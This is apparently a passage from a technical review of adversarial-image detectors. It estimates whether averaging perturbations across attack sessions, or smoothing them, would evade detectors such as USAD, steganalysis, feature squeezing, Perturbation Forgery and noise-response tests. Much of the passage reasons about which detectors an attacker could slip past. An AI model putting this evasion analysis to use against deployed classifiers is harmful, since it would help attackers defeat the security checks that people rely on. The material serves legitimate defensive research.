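Shrinking a perturbation makes it harder to detect, but the budget at which detection power starts to fall varies widely with the detector and the model. On ResNet-50, SAMMD loses more than half its power between budgets of 8 and 4, while USAD loses hardly any until the budget drops below 4. On the transformer, USAD loses none. The figures for SAMMD are also inconsistent. For PGD on CIFAR-10, at a budget of 4 with batches of 50, Zhou and colleagues report a power of 83% in one experiment and 56% in another with the same stated settings.

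A DIM average is about as large as an ordinary perturbation with a budget of 9, and therefore at least as large as the largest perturbations in the table. Judging by size alone, USAD should easily detect a batch of 50 such averages, and SAMMD should detect it nearly as easily. Perturbations from attacks whose sessions agree more closely, such as VMI, shrink less when averaged and should be even easier to detect.

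However, the comparison favours the defender because Zhou and colleagues tested only adversarial images that had fooled the classifier. DIM averages fool their targets 37.3% of the time. In a separate experiment on CIFAR-10, Zhou and colleagues generated the adversarial images using three other networks, including a Swin Transformer, and took the features from ResNet-18. At a budget of 4, USAD still had 100% power, while SAMMD's power ranged from 19% to 79%. This result is encouraging for the transfer setting, but it doesn't show how well USAD would detect the many images that fail to fool the target.

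At worst, the test would be unable to tell the failed images from clean ones, and they would dilute the batch. Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of dilution directly, using PGD at a budget of 4 and batches of 50. When 40% of the batch was adversarial, close to DIM's success rate, USAD had a power of 90%. At 20%, its power fell to 35%, although the variance discrepancy alone still had a power of 78%.

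Larger batches can make up for a weaker signal, but at a steep price. If η is the adversarial share of the batch and Δ is the difference between clean and adversarial images in the statistic being tested, Zhou and colleagues show that reliable detection requires

$$\frac{nm}{n+m}\,\eta^2\Delta^2$$

to exceed a constant that depends on the tolerated error rates. Here n is the size of the reference set and m the size of the batch. Halving the adversarial share therefore calls for about four times as much data. If averaging reduced Δ by the same factor as the perturbation's L2 norm, 0.56 for DIM, the test would need about 3.2 times as much. The defender has to enlarge the reference set too, because with 100 reference images the first factor stays below 100 however many queries arrive.

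### Pixel variance and feature spread

Yang and colleagues say their averaged perturbations are stealthier because averaging reduces the perturbations' variance. This is the variance of the pixel changes within one picture, whereas USAD tests for a change in the variance of the classifier's features across many pictures. The reduction therefore doesn't imply that averaging hides an attack from USAD.

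An attack can widen or narrow the spread of a feature's values. Suppose a single feature takes the values −2, 0 and 2 for three clean pictures. An attack might push them apart, to −4, 0 and 4, or draw them together, to 0, 1 and 1. The result depends on the size of each perturbation and the direction in which it moves the features. If the parts that averaging cancels had little effect on the features, averaging would hardly change the spread.

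In Zhou and colleagues' results, size and spread are only loosely connected. Against ResNet-18 at a budget of 1, the fast gradient sign method changed the spread three times as much as AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. The variance discrepancy detected the fast gradient sign method 79% of the time and AutoAttack 26% of the time. Some of this gap may come from size, since the fast gradient sign method changes nearly every value by the full budget. On the vision transformer, though, the larger perturbation from the same method was harder to detect, with the statistic's power falling from 81% at a budget of 3 to 64% at a budget of 8.

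Even the direction of the change varies between studies. Zhou and colleagues found that features were more widely spread in adversarial images than in clean ones. In *Feature Statistics with Uncertainty Help Adversarial Robustness*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) summarised each image by the mean and standard deviation of its feature maps in a hidden layer, and found that both varied less from image to image after an attack. Their classifier was adversarially trained, which may explain the difference, and their measure of spread differs from USAD's. The variance discrepancy squares the difference between the two groups, so it responds to a change in either direction.

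### What FID adds

Yang and colleagues did report one measure that compares distributions, the Fréchet inception distance (FID). It passes two sets of images through Inception, a network trained to recognise objects, and summarises the features of each set by their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The distance between the two summaries is

$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

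where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. A lower value means that the two sets are more alike. Researchers usually use FID to judge image generators.

In *Adversarial Example Soups*, averaging ten DIM sessions lowered FID from 95.5 to 70.0. Averaging also lowered FID for the other nine attacks, though for VMI only from 96.9 to 93.0. These scores are the paper's only evidence that averaging brings the distribution of adversarial images closer to that of clean images, and they suggest better statistical stealthiness.

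The 25-point drop in FID is weak evidence about detection because FID has no threshold or false positive rate, so the drop can't be converted into a detection rate. Yang and colleagues also give no FID value for two sets of clean photographs, which would show how much of the remaining 70 is due to the attack. They used only 1,000 images, while the standard version of FID has 2,048 features. Estimating a covariance matrix of that size from so few images is unreliable and tends to inflate the score.

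Yang and colleagues made these perturbations on Inception-v3, and FID uses a network of the same design. The score may therefore partly measure how strongly an attack disturbs its own surrogate. That would fit the results for FIA and NAA, the two attacks designed to disrupt internal features, which have the highest values (137 and 123 before averaging). A defender whose classifier has a different architecture could see a different ranking of the attacks.

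An averaged perturbation can be less visible than another perturbation and still move images further from the distribution of clean photographs, as measured by FID. The PGN average is fainter than a single MI perturbation and scores much better on SSIM and LPIPS, but its images have an FID of 101, compared with 84 for the MI images.

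## Detectors that look for noise left in the image

A detector that judges one image at a time, with no batch to compare and no clean original to subtract, can still look for traces of a perturbation. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, but an ordinary perturbation often raises one pixel and lowers the next, which adds fine detail that the scene did not contain.

Averaging across sessions weakens the fine noise these detectors look for wherever the sessions disagree. Smoothing across neighbouring pixels removes most of that noise, even if the perturbation stays strong. The studies below tested detection only on single perturbations, so all claims here about averages are inferred. The estimates use r, the share of a perturbation's mean square that remains after averaging, which is about 0.31 for ten sessions of DIM and 0.88 for VMI.

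### Principal components

*Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) introduced one of the first detectors of this kind, now mainly of historical interest. The detector uses principal component analysis, which ranks the patterns in a set of images by how much of the variation they account for. In photographs, the top-ranked patterns are broad areas of light and dark, and the lowest-ranked are mostly fine detail, in which clean images hardly vary.

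The detector measures how strongly each pattern is present in an image and divides by that pattern's standard deviation in the training images:

$$c_j=\frac{v_j\cdot(x-\bar x)}{\sqrt{\lambda_j}}$$

Here v_j is pattern j, λ_j is its variance and x̄ is the average training image. A perturbation δ adds v_j·δ/√λ_j to the coefficient of pattern j, which is large when λ_j is small. If a pattern's strength typically varies by 2 levels among clean images, a perturbation that changes it by 10 levels shifts the coefficient by five standard deviations. The detector's score is the variance of the coefficients for the lowest-ranked patterns.

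Every adversarial image made with the fast gradient sign method and a step of 10 levels scored more than ten standard deviations above the clean average, and the AUC was 1.00 on all three datasets. Images made with the iterative method, in steps of one level, were harder to detect. The AUC was still 1.00 on handwritten digits, but it was 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.92 on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs.

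The extra variance is proportional to the perturbation's mean square in the low-ranked patterns. If averaging leaves the mix of coarse and fine detail unchanged, it multiplies the extra variance by r. With DIM's r, a score ten standard deviations above the clean average would fall to about three standard deviations above it, which is still easy to detect. If scores are normally distributed, the same reduction would lower the AUC of 0.92 to about 0.67, while VMI's r would lower it to about 0.90. A spatially smoothed perturbation contains little of the low-ranked patterns, so the detector would probably miss it at any ordinary strength.

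In *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) describe the detector as effective only on handwritten digits, contradicting the earlier good results on photographs.

### Steganalysis

Steganalysis is the detection of messages hidden in images. Hiding a message changes many pixel values slightly, as an attack does, so Liu and colleagues applied two existing sets of steganalytic measurements to adversarial images.

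The smaller set, SPAM, describes patterns in the successive differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with the values 100, 101, 103 and 104 has the differences 1, 2 and 1. Adding the perturbation (2, −2, 2, −2) changes the row to 102, 99, 105 and 102, with differences of −3, 6 and −3. Such zigzags are much rarer in photographs than gentle slopes. For each pair of successive differences from −3 to 3, SPAM estimates the probability of each value of the next difference. This gives 343 numbers for horizontal and vertical neighbours and another 343 for diagonal ones. The larger set, SRM, predicts each pixel from its neighbours in 45 ways and derives 34,671 numbers from the prediction errors.

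Liu and colleagues used 40,000 ImageNet pictures and trained a separate detector for each attack and budget. The table gives the percentage of adversarial images that the detectors caught.

| Budget | SPAM, one-step attack | SPAM, iterative attack | SRM, one-step attack | SRM, iterative attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.3 | 94.1 | 97.9 | 97.0 |
| 4 | 95.6 | 94.7 | 98.2 | 97.2 |
| 6 | 96.3 | 95.5 | 98.6 | 97.6 |
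| 8 | 97.1 | 96.0 | 99.0 | 98.1 |

False positive rates were 2% to 6% at a budget of 2 and 1% to 4% at a budget of 8. Detection improves as the budget increases because a larger perturbation adds more to the differences between neighbouring pixels, while the picture's contribution stays the same.

Attacks that search for the smallest successful change were harder to detect. SPAM caught 85% of DeepFool's images and 68% of the Carlini-Wagner attack's, while SRM caught 95% and 91%. Giving more weight to pixels that an attack would probably change raised SRM's detection rate against the Carlini-Wagner attack to 93%, but the defender must simulate attacks on the protected classifier to find those pixels.

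DIM averages should leave plenty of noise for these detectors to find. Their typical change is 6.4 levels, about three times that of the one-step perturbations at a budget of 2, which SPAM caught 94% of the time. But that detector was trained on the same attack and budget. One trained on full-strength perturbations might do much worse on averages.

A simpler method shows more clearly why smoothing matters. Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples*, predict each pixel by taking half the sum of the four adjacent pixels and subtracting a quarter of the sum of the four diagonal ones. They then average the gaps between the actual and predicted values, giving more weight to flat areas. For a wave pattern with frequencies ω_x and ω_y across and down the picture, the filter multiplies the wave by

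$$(1-\cos\omega_x)(1-\cos\omega_y)$$

A checkerboard of single pixels, the finest possible pattern, has both frequencies equal to π, so this factor is 4 and a perturbation of 16 levels leaves a gap of 64 at every pixel. For a wave that repeats every 16 pixels in both directions, the factor is 0.006, and a perturbation of the same strength leaves a gap of at most 0.1.

Schöttle and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. They set the threshold at the highest score among 50,000 clean training images, and none of the clean test images exceeded it. PGD perturbations were undetectable at a budget of about 13 levels. The detection rate was 53% at about 26 levels, 98% at 38 and 100% at 51.

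Because this curve is steep, the effect of averaging would depend on the perturbation's starting strength. Averaging shrinks DIM's perturbation to 56% of its size. The same reduction would take a perturbation of 38 levels to about 21, where the detection rate is below 53%, but a perturbation of 102 levels would shrink to 57 and remain fully detectable. These budgets are far too large for natural photographs, so only the shape of the curve is relevant here.

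The study also contains indirect evidence that smoothness makes perturbations harder to detect. Perturbations computed on an adversarially trained classifier were much harder to detect, with a detection rate of only 5% at a budget of about 77 levels and 85% at 102. Based on preliminary checks, Schöttle and colleagues attribute this to pixels changing more uniformly, which keeps them closer to the values the filter predicts.

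### Frequency content

Corbino (2026), in *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations*, reduces fine detail to one number. The score is essentially the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels, divided by the sum of squared pixel values. At a budget of 16, the fast gradient sign method raised the score of a photograph of peppers to between 4.1 and 5.0 times its clean value, depending on how precisely the detector estimates the differences. PGD raised it to between 1.9 and 2.2 times. A smooth wave with the same largest change left the score within 1% of its clean value, so the detector responds to fine detail and not to strength alone. (The wave was a control, not an attack.)

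If a perturbation is unrelated to the picture's own edges, its squared differences add to the picture's, and averaging multiplies the added part by r. In the version where PGD raised the score by a factor of 1.94, an averaged perturbation with DIM's r would raise it by a factor of 1.3, and one with VMI's r by 1.8. Whether a factor of 1.3 is enough for detection depends on how much the scores of clean photographs vary, and one photograph isn't enough to measure that. They probably vary by much more than 30%, because grass contains far more fine detail than sky.

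A detector can partly account for such differences by combining several measurements. *FeatureLens* combines nine frequency measurements, including the shares of energy in low, middle and high frequencies, with 42 others, most of which describe local changes in brightness.

*How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues, Politecnico di Milano, 2025) offers the most direct test of a spectral detector on smoothed perturbations. The researchers compared four attacks that repeatedly query the target model. They made 150 adversarial images per attack, with a budget of about 26 levels, and trained classifiers (support vector machines) to separate these from the originals using each image's discrete cosine transform.

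| Attack | AUC | Adversarial images caught (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE, which blurs its gradient estimates | 0.50 ± 0.03 | 1 |
| SimBA | 0.63 ± 0.12 | 26 |
| SimBA-DCT, which mainly changes low frequencies | 0.73 ± 0.12 | 47 |
| Square Attack | 0.96 ± 0.09 | 91 |

Panebianco and colleagues overstate ECLIPSE's result when they call it perfect stealthiness. An AUC of 0.50 means that this classifier, trained on a small set, did no better than chance, and another detector might still find a difference. Every adversarial image was a picture of a cat that the attack tried to get classified as a dog. The data were also unbalanced. The classifier for ECLIPSE was 87% accurate but caught almost no adversarial images, so roughly seven in eight of its images must have been clean.

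The blur doesn't explain the whole result either. Removing it gave an AUC of 0.68, and removing a different component instead gave 0.71, with both figures uncertain by about 0.1. ECLIPSE also blurs across neighbouring pixels within one run, so its result is weak evidence about averages of several sessions.

SimBA-DCT's low-frequency changes fill a square block in the spectrum, and the detector caught nearly half of the attack's images without flagging any clean ones. Even a perturbation that contains only low frequencies could therefore be detected if its spectrum has a sharp edge that photographs lack.

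Averages of sessions probably keep some fine detail. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) reports that the middle and high frequencies of a perturbation fool convolutional networks, while the low and middle frequencies fool transformers. If the sessions share the part of the perturbation that fools the model, an average computed on a convolutional surrogate should still contain detail that a spectral detector can find. An average computed on a transformer might be coarser and harder to detect.

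### Feature squeezing

Another approach is to filter the image and check whether the classifier changes its answer. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, reduce the number of brightness levels or smooth the picture, then compare the classifier's probabilities before and after:

$$\text{score}(x)=\max_k\,\lVert f(x)-f(s_k(x))\rVert_1$$

Here f(x) is the list of probabilities, s_k is one of the filters, and the double bars add up the absolute differences. If filtering changes the probabilities from 90% cat and 10% dog to 20% cat and 80% dog, the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. For ImageNet, the best combination used a threshold of 1.21 and three filters. One reduced each colour channel to 32 levels, another replaced each pixel with the median of a two-by-two block, and the third averaged similar patches from different parts of the picture.

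This detector caught 86% of the adversarial images that had fooled the classifier, with a false positive rate of 8%. It did best against the Carlini-Wagner attacks, catching 91% to 100% of their images. But it caught only 64% of images from the iterative sign method and 43% from the fast gradient sign method, although their perturbation budgets were only about 1 and 2 levels, respectively.

Xu and colleagues suspect that these two attacks did better because they change the picture more overall than the Carlini-Wagner attacks do, and the filters work best on small changes. Other results in the study fit this explanation. After two-by-two median filtering, the classifier correctly labelled 81% to 84% of images from one version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, but only 28% from the iterative sign method and 22% from the fast gradient sign method.

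If that explanation is right, averaging could make feature squeezing more effective, since it makes the perturbation smaller and so easier for a filter to remove. Averaging may also help by giving the noise many values between −ε and +ε. In a flat part of a picture, fast-gradient-sign noise consists only of +ε and −ε, so the median of any few values is also +ε or −ε, and the filter cannot make the noise fainter. If ε is 16, for example, the median of 16, −16 and 16 is 16. After averaging, the values might be 6, −3 and 1, which have a median of 1.

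Yang and colleagues' transfer results are consistent with this. Averaging DIM perturbations hardly raised their success rate against the defence that reduces the number of brightness levels. Rounding brightness values so coarsely may erase much of a faint averaged perturbation.

The detection rate could still be low for two reasons. First, a typical change of 6.4 levels is more than six times the largest change in the iterative images, and feature squeezing missed over a third of those. Second, a score exceeds 1.21 only if at least 61% of the probability moves between labels, so an average that narrowly fools the target may score below the threshold. Images that fail to fool the classifier are even harder to detect. Xu and colleagues' detector flagged 25% of them, a rough figure based on about a dozen images.

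A perturbation without fine detail may pass through a smoothing filter almost unchanged. If it raises every pixel in the filter's window by 16 levels, the median also rises by 16. The classifier then makes the same mistake before and after filtering, so the score stays low. In Panebianco and colleagues' experiments, JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, also had little effect on blurred perturbations. Compression lowered the target's confidence in the wrong label by less than 0.3 for 89% of ECLIPSE's images, compared with 24% when the attack ran without its blur.

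The drawback for the attacker is that smoother perturbations are easier to see. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. An attack restricted to low frequencies needed a perturbation budget of about 16 to do the damage that a high-frequency attack did at 2, and it left conspicuous wavy marks. In the Milan study, over half of the viewers found ECLIPSE's perturbations more visible with the blur than without it.

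Nie and colleagues use a newer method related to feature squeezing. They blur the image, compare CLIP's internal features before and after, and flag the image if the similarity is too low. In a test on 1,000 ImageNet images, the features of clean images stayed stable even under heavy blurring, while those of adversarial images changed sharply at a perturbation budget of only 1. Random noise of up to 4 levels made almost no difference.

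The result for random noise suggests that averaging would not defeat this detector. The session-specific part of a perturbation may act much like random noise on the target, so cancelling it should change the similarity very little. However, Nie and colleagues computed their perturbations on CLIP itself. A transferred perturbation may disturb the features less, whether or not it is averaged.

### Perturbation Forgery

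A detector trained on one attack often misses others. In *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery* (CVPR 2025), Wang, Li and colleagues try to solve this by training on synthetic noise that surrounds the noise of real attacks. They assume that all attacks within the same budget produce statistically similar noise. If so, many random variations on one attack's noise should also cover other attacks, including ones not yet invented.

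One approach fits a multivariate normal distribution to 1,000 perturbations from the fast gradient sign method, capturing the average value at each position and how the values vary together. For each batch of training images, it alters the distribution slightly and draws new noise from it. It keeps the noise only at sharp edges within the parts of the picture that stand out or influence a classifier most. It then adds this noise to half of the clean images and trains a network to distinguish the altered images from the clean ones.

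On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 4, the detector's AUC was between 0.986 and 0.994 against eight gradient-based attacks it had not been trained on. Yang and colleagues averaged three of these attacks in their own experiments: MI (0.993), NI (0.993) and DIM (0.986). Attacks that use generative models were harder to detect, with AUCs from 0.92 to 0.99. The detector takes about 0.05 seconds per image and does not need access to the protected classifier.

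The theoretical support for this coverage is weaker than these results. Wang and colleagues prove that the noise distributions of any two attacks lie within a fixed distance of each other, but the proof uses only the perturbation budget. Averaged perturbations stay within that budget, so the theorem applies to them, but it also applies to a perturbation of zero, which leaves the image clean. The theorem therefore can't explain how the detector separates adversarial images from clean ones, or guarantee that it will detect averaged perturbations.

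A better guide is how well the detector works when its training noise differs from the real noise. The arrangement of the training noise evidently matters a great deal. When Wang and colleagues stopped restricting the synthetic noise to sharp edges, the AUC against two diffusion-based attacks fell from 0.92 to between 0.52 and 0.55. The AUC stayed at 0.99 against a generative attack that spreads its noise over the whole image.

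Detection also depends on how strong the perturbation is compared with the training noise. *Detecting Adversarial Data via Perturbation Forgery* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, varied the budgets of the training noise and the test attacks separately. A detector trained on faint noise could also detect stronger attacks, but one trained on strong noise struggled with fainter ones. A DIM average from a budget of 16 has a typical change of 6.4 levels, so it should be strong enough for a detector trained at a budget of 4 to detect, but one trained at 16 might miss it. If the attacker averaged perturbations with a budget of 4, the typical change would be only about 1.6 levels, and the detector trained at 4 might miss that average too.

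In other respects, averaged noise may fit the cover well. A single fast-gradient-sign perturbation takes only two values, while the synthetic noise varies continuously. Averaging ten sessions also produces many intermediate values, and the session-specific part approaches the bell-shaped distribution that the method assumes. Before the random alterations, each piece of synthetic noise is a weighted sum of the 1,000 original perturbations. However, those perturbations come from different pictures, and the weights do not make the result fainter.

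Spatially smoothed perturbations are more likely to fall outside the range that the synthetic noise covers. This noise has the fine detail of perturbations made by the fast gradient sign method, and restricting it to edges breaks it up further. To save memory, Wang and colleagues also generate the noise in tiles 32 pixels wide and join them, so it cannot contain a broad pattern that spans the picture. None of the eight gradient-based attacks in the main test is restricted to low frequencies, so the high AUCs are weak evidence that the detector would catch smooth perturbations.

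## Detectors that test how the classifier responds

A perturbation changes the label only if it moves the classifier's internal features far enough for a wrong class to score highest. The distance required doesn't shrink when the pixel changes get fainter, so detectors that examine the classifier's response could keep working on averaged perturbations after most of the noise in the image has gone. As with the noise detectors, the experiments cover only single perturbations, so the conclusions about averaged ones are inferred.

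### The minimum shift inside the network

Most image classifiers end with a linear step. The network turns the picture into a list of features φ(x), each class has a list of weights w, and the class with the highest score w·φ(x) becomes the label. If the correct class y leads a wrong class z by m, the perturbation must change the features by an amount Δφ such that

$$(w_z-w_y)\cdot\Delta\phi>m,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \lVert\Delta\phi\rVert>\frac{m}{\lVert w_z-w_y\rVert}$$

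If the lead is 6 and the weight difference has length 2, the features must move by more than 3, whether the pixels change by 16 levels or by 2.

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, compared adversarial perturbations with random noise of about the same size. The adversarial perturbations moved the network's features much further, and much more in the direction that favours the wrong class. A perturbation's size in pixels is therefore a poor guide to its effect inside the network.

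The minimum shift doesn't guarantee detection, because the defender has no clean image to compare with. A detector can only test whether the features, or their response to some further change, are unusual for an image with that label. The minimum also applies only to images that fool the protected classifier, so a transferred perturbation that fails to fool it may hardly shift the features.

### Adding noise and watching the scores

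Roth and colleagues add random noise η to an image that the classifier has labelled y, and measure how much each other class z gains on y:

$$g_z(x)=\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[(f_z-f_y)(x+\eta)\big]-(f_z-f_y)(x)$$

Here f_z is the score of class z. The detector standardises each gain using clean images, because some pairs of classes are easier to confuse than others, and flags the image if any class's gain exceeds its threshold.

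The test works because an ordinary adversarial image lies in a narrow, cone-shaped region surrounded by images the classifier labels correctly. Noise pushes the image out of the cone, so the correct class's score rises more than the others, though usually not enough to overtake the wrong label's. On five ImageNet networks, with a budget of 2, the test caught 99.6% to 99.9% of PGD examples, with false positive rates between 0.3% and 1.9%.

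*A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) combines a noise test with a count of the gradient steps needed to change the image's label. Clean images usually withstand random noise, but a few gradient steps change their label. Ordinary adversarial images also need few steps, but their class probabilities change sharply under noise. Images deliberately made stable under noise passed the noise test, but they could be detected by their step count, because they lay so deep in the wrong class's region that they needed many more steps.

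The combined detector caught 97.6% of PGD examples and 98.1% of Carlini-Wagner examples on ImageNet, with a budget of about 8 and a false positive rate of 5%. Checking a clean image took about five seconds, mostly because of the gradient steps.

Both studies attacked the protected network directly. Huang, Wang and Wang (2019) point out in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Detection by Random Perturbations* that adversarial examples transferred from another model defeat many countermeasures. They report that their noise-response test also withstands black-box attacks, in which the attacker can't see inside the model. USAD's covariance statistic applies a similar idea to batches.

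Detection rates for most detectors of this kind fall sharply when an attacker knows the detector and optimises against it.

### Transforming the image

A defender can also shift, rotate or blur the image and check whether the classifier's answer changes. Nesti, Biondi and Buttazzo (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples by Input Transformations, Defense Perturbations, and Voting*, compared ten such transformations. Most of these move or distort the perturbation, whereas feature squeezing filters the image to remove it. The system compared the class probabilities from each of three networks before and after the transformation, and raised an alarm if the difference was large for at least two of them.

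For standard adversarial examples from one attack, the AUC was at least 0.93 with every transformation. But examples made to withstand translation, blur and noise were also stable under the other transformations, especially mild ones. Some transformations gave an AUC below 0.5 for these examples, and even Gaussian noise gave only about 0.82.

Nesti and colleagues detect transformation-resistant adversarial examples by adding a fixed pattern, called a "defense perturbation", to every incoming image. They computed the pattern from 1,000 such examples and their clean originals so that each image would keep its current label when untransformed but return to its correct label when transformed. The two labels differ for a resistant adversarial image but not for a clean one, so a mismatch exposes the attack.

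As an unwanted side effect, the pattern makes standard adversarial examples resistant to transformations, but adding it is usually enough to disturb their label. The full detector therefore compares the original image with the patterned one, and the patterned one with its transformed version, and uses the larger difference. On the resistant examples, the AUC rose to at least 0.88 for every transformation.

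An averaged perturbation might resemble either kind of example. DIM resizes the picture at random during each session, so averaging ten sessions combines perturbations made under different random resizings. The average could therefore be more stable under resizing than the perturbation from any single session. It is uncertain whether the defense perturbation would undo this stability, because Nesti and colleagues fitted it to targeted examples computed directly on the three protected networks.

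*AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) replaces the single transformation with ten random ones, including flips, blurring and JPEG compression. It measures how often the label changes, how far the ten labels disagree, how uncertain the classifier is, and how consistent its features remain at an early and a middle layer. A small network turns these five numbers into a decision with an uncertainty estimate. A separate network, trained on adversarial images, also examines the image itself.

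AEGIS is one of the few detectors with results for transferred examples. On Tiny ImageNet, its AUC was 0.961 for the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and 0.942 for PGD. When Boughdiri and colleagues computed the perturbations on ResNet-50 or DenseNet-121 and used AEGIS to protect a ResNet-18, the AUC fell to 0.903–0.912 for FGSM and 0.882–0.891 for PGD. These lower figures include any images that failed to fool ResNet-18, so the drop could come from failed attacks or from transferred examples being more stable.

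Removing the five stability measurements lowered the overall AUC only from 0.921 to 0.887, so much of the detection did not depend on them. The paper also describes the final classifier as trained only on clean images, which is hard to reconcile with its six output categories of clean and adversarial images.

### Comparing layers and networks

*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) follows a perturbation through the network layer by layer. If d_k is the mean squared change in the features at layer k, the amplification at the next layer is

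$$A_k=\frac{d_{k+1}}{d_k}$$

Across 12 combinations of dataset and network, at least one amplification exceeded the normal range in 87.5% of attacked images, compared with 3.6% of images that had only been cropped, flipped or given random noise. The largest amplification made up 70% of the total on average, so most of the amplification tends to happen in one place.

Amplification is a ratio, so a fainter perturbation does not necessarily reduce it. Suppose the mean squared change is 10 going into a layer and 50 coming out, an amplification of 5. If the layer responds linearly, halving the perturbation divides both figures by four and leaves the amplification at 5.

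Averaging could even increase the amplification. Averaging ten DIM sessions keeps about 31% of the mean squared change in the pixels. If the class scores still changed by the same amount, the total amplification from pixels to class scores would rise by a factor of 3.2. Because the total is the product of the layers' amplifications, at least one layer would have to amplify the change more than before.

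These measurements need the clean original, so the working detector uses two substitutes. The first uses small networks, trained on clean images, to reconstruct the features of earlier layers from those of the last layer. Large reconstruction errors concentrated in a few layers suggest an attack. The second applies slight, learned transformations to the image and measures how much the prediction changes relative to the features, giving more weight to images whose label is uncertain.

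The detector measures how far each of the two results is from its typical clean value, then squares and adds these distances. An unusually low result therefore raises the score just as an unusually high one does, which could help detect abnormally stable images. On ImageNet, the AUC was above 0.999 for PGD with a budget of about 5, 0.976 for the fast gradient sign method and 0.912 for the Carlini-Wagner attack.

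Rojas's Leiden master's thesis, *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection* (2025), uses the protected classifier's architecture and weights as a "teacher" and trains ten smaller "students" to reproduce the teacher's features on clean images. The anomaly score rises when the students' features differ from the teacher's or from one another's.

The ImageNet results contradict Rojas's argument that there should be "no safe haven" for an attacker. Rojas reasons that changing the label usually requires a shift in the teacher's features that the students can't reproduce. The table gives the partial AUC for false positive rates up to 20%, where perfect detection scores 0.200 and guessing scores 0.020. The Mahalanobis detector, which Rojas used for comparison, measures how far an image's features are from the typical features of each class.

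| PGD budget | Classifier accuracy (%) | Student-teacher | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.021 | 0.133 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.023 | 0.154 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.030 | 0.175 |
| 32 | 0 | 0.068 | 0.191 |
| 64 | 0 | 0.179 | 0.197 |

At a budget of 4, the attack defeats the classifier every time, yet the student-teacher detector does little better than guessing. The Mahalanobis detector does much better, so the perturbations do leave a trace in the features. (It had some help, since its training included images from the fast gradient sign method.)

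The student-teacher score seems to depend more on the strength of the pixel changes than on the change of label. At a budget of 16, its partial AUC was 0.124 for the fast gradient sign method, which changes nearly every pixel value by the full budget, and only 0.030 for PGD. Averaging would presumably lower the partial AUC further, but on ImageNet it is already low.

### Two predictions about averaged perturbations

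Tests that add noise to an input or transform it depend on how stable the wrong label is. Averaging could plausibly make that label either more or less stable.

The argument that averaging makes perturbations more stable assumes that an ordinary perturbation partly fits small bumps in the loss, and that a little noise disturbs this fit. Which bumps each session fits depends partly on chance, so averaging would cancel much of this fitting. The average would then lie in a flatter region, where noise changes the class scores less, so tests that look for a change in the scores would get weaker.

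The opposing argument is that averaging makes these tests stronger. The averaged perturbation is smaller, so it moves the image less far past the decision boundary, where the label changes. Noise or a slight rotation can then push the image back more easily.

These arguments concern two different quantities, so both could be right. Let M be the wrong label's lead over the correct one. If noise with standard deviation σ is small, the average change in M is

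$$\mathbb{E}_\eta[M(x+\eta)]-M(x)\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)$$

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M and Tr(H) measures its overall curvature. Individual results scatter around this average by roughly σ times the length of the gradient. The first argument concerns the curvature, while the second concerns M itself.

Suppose the scatter is 1 and follows a normal distribution. With invented values for the lead and its average drop, the label changes this often:

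| Perturbation | Lead before noise | Average drop | Label changes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 2.5 | 1.0 | 7 |
| Average in a flatter region | 2.5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Average nearer the boundary | 1.5 | 1.0 | 31 |
| Average with both properties | 1.5 | 0.2 | 10 |

In the last row, a test that counts label changes gets slightly stronger, while Roth and colleagues' test gets weaker because it measures the average drop. Noise-response tests may therefore react differently to averaging.

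### Weighing the premises

The first argument is weak where it extends from the surrogate to the target. A session's perturbation fits the bumps in the surrogate's loss, and Wu and colleagues found that these bumps differ between models. The perturbation may therefore already be fairly stable on the target, which would leave averaging little instability to remove. Zeng and colleagues' plots of averages along a fine-tuning run support the argument, but each average comes from a single session.

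Yang and colleagues' transfer results offer a rough check of whether averaging makes adversarial images more stable under transformations. Two of their targets were R&P, which randomly resizes and pads each picture before classifying it, and an adversarially trained network with no such transformation. Averaging raised DIM's success rate from 16.6% to 31.0% against R&P and from 16.6% to 28.8% against the other network. Across eight of the attacks, the average gain was 10.1 percentage points against R&P and 10.3 points against the other network. Averaging thus seems to help no more when the target transforms the image than when it doesn't. However, these success rates don't show whether the same image keeps its wrong label before and after a transformation.

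The second argument assumes that a smaller perturbation moves an image less far past the boundary. This would be true if the attacker only scaled the perturbation down. Roth and colleagues gradually blended clean images into adversarial ones and found that the label changed 43% of the way along, on average. Scaling a perturbation to 56% of its size, the typical reduction for DIM, would leave the image only slightly past that point.

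Averaging mainly removes the parts of a perturbation that do little to move the image towards the target's boundary, so an averaged perturbation can be shorter than a single one and still move the image just as far past the boundary. Averaged perturbations also transfer better, which suggests that the resulting images do not generally fall short of the boundary.

The rest of the second argument has better support. Stronger perturbations can be harder for a stability test to detect. When Yu and colleagues raised the perturbation budget from about 8 to about 26, their detection rate fell from 97.6% to 89.6% for PGD and from 98.1% to 57.0% for the Carlini-Wagner attack, which they note can push images much further into the wrong class's region.

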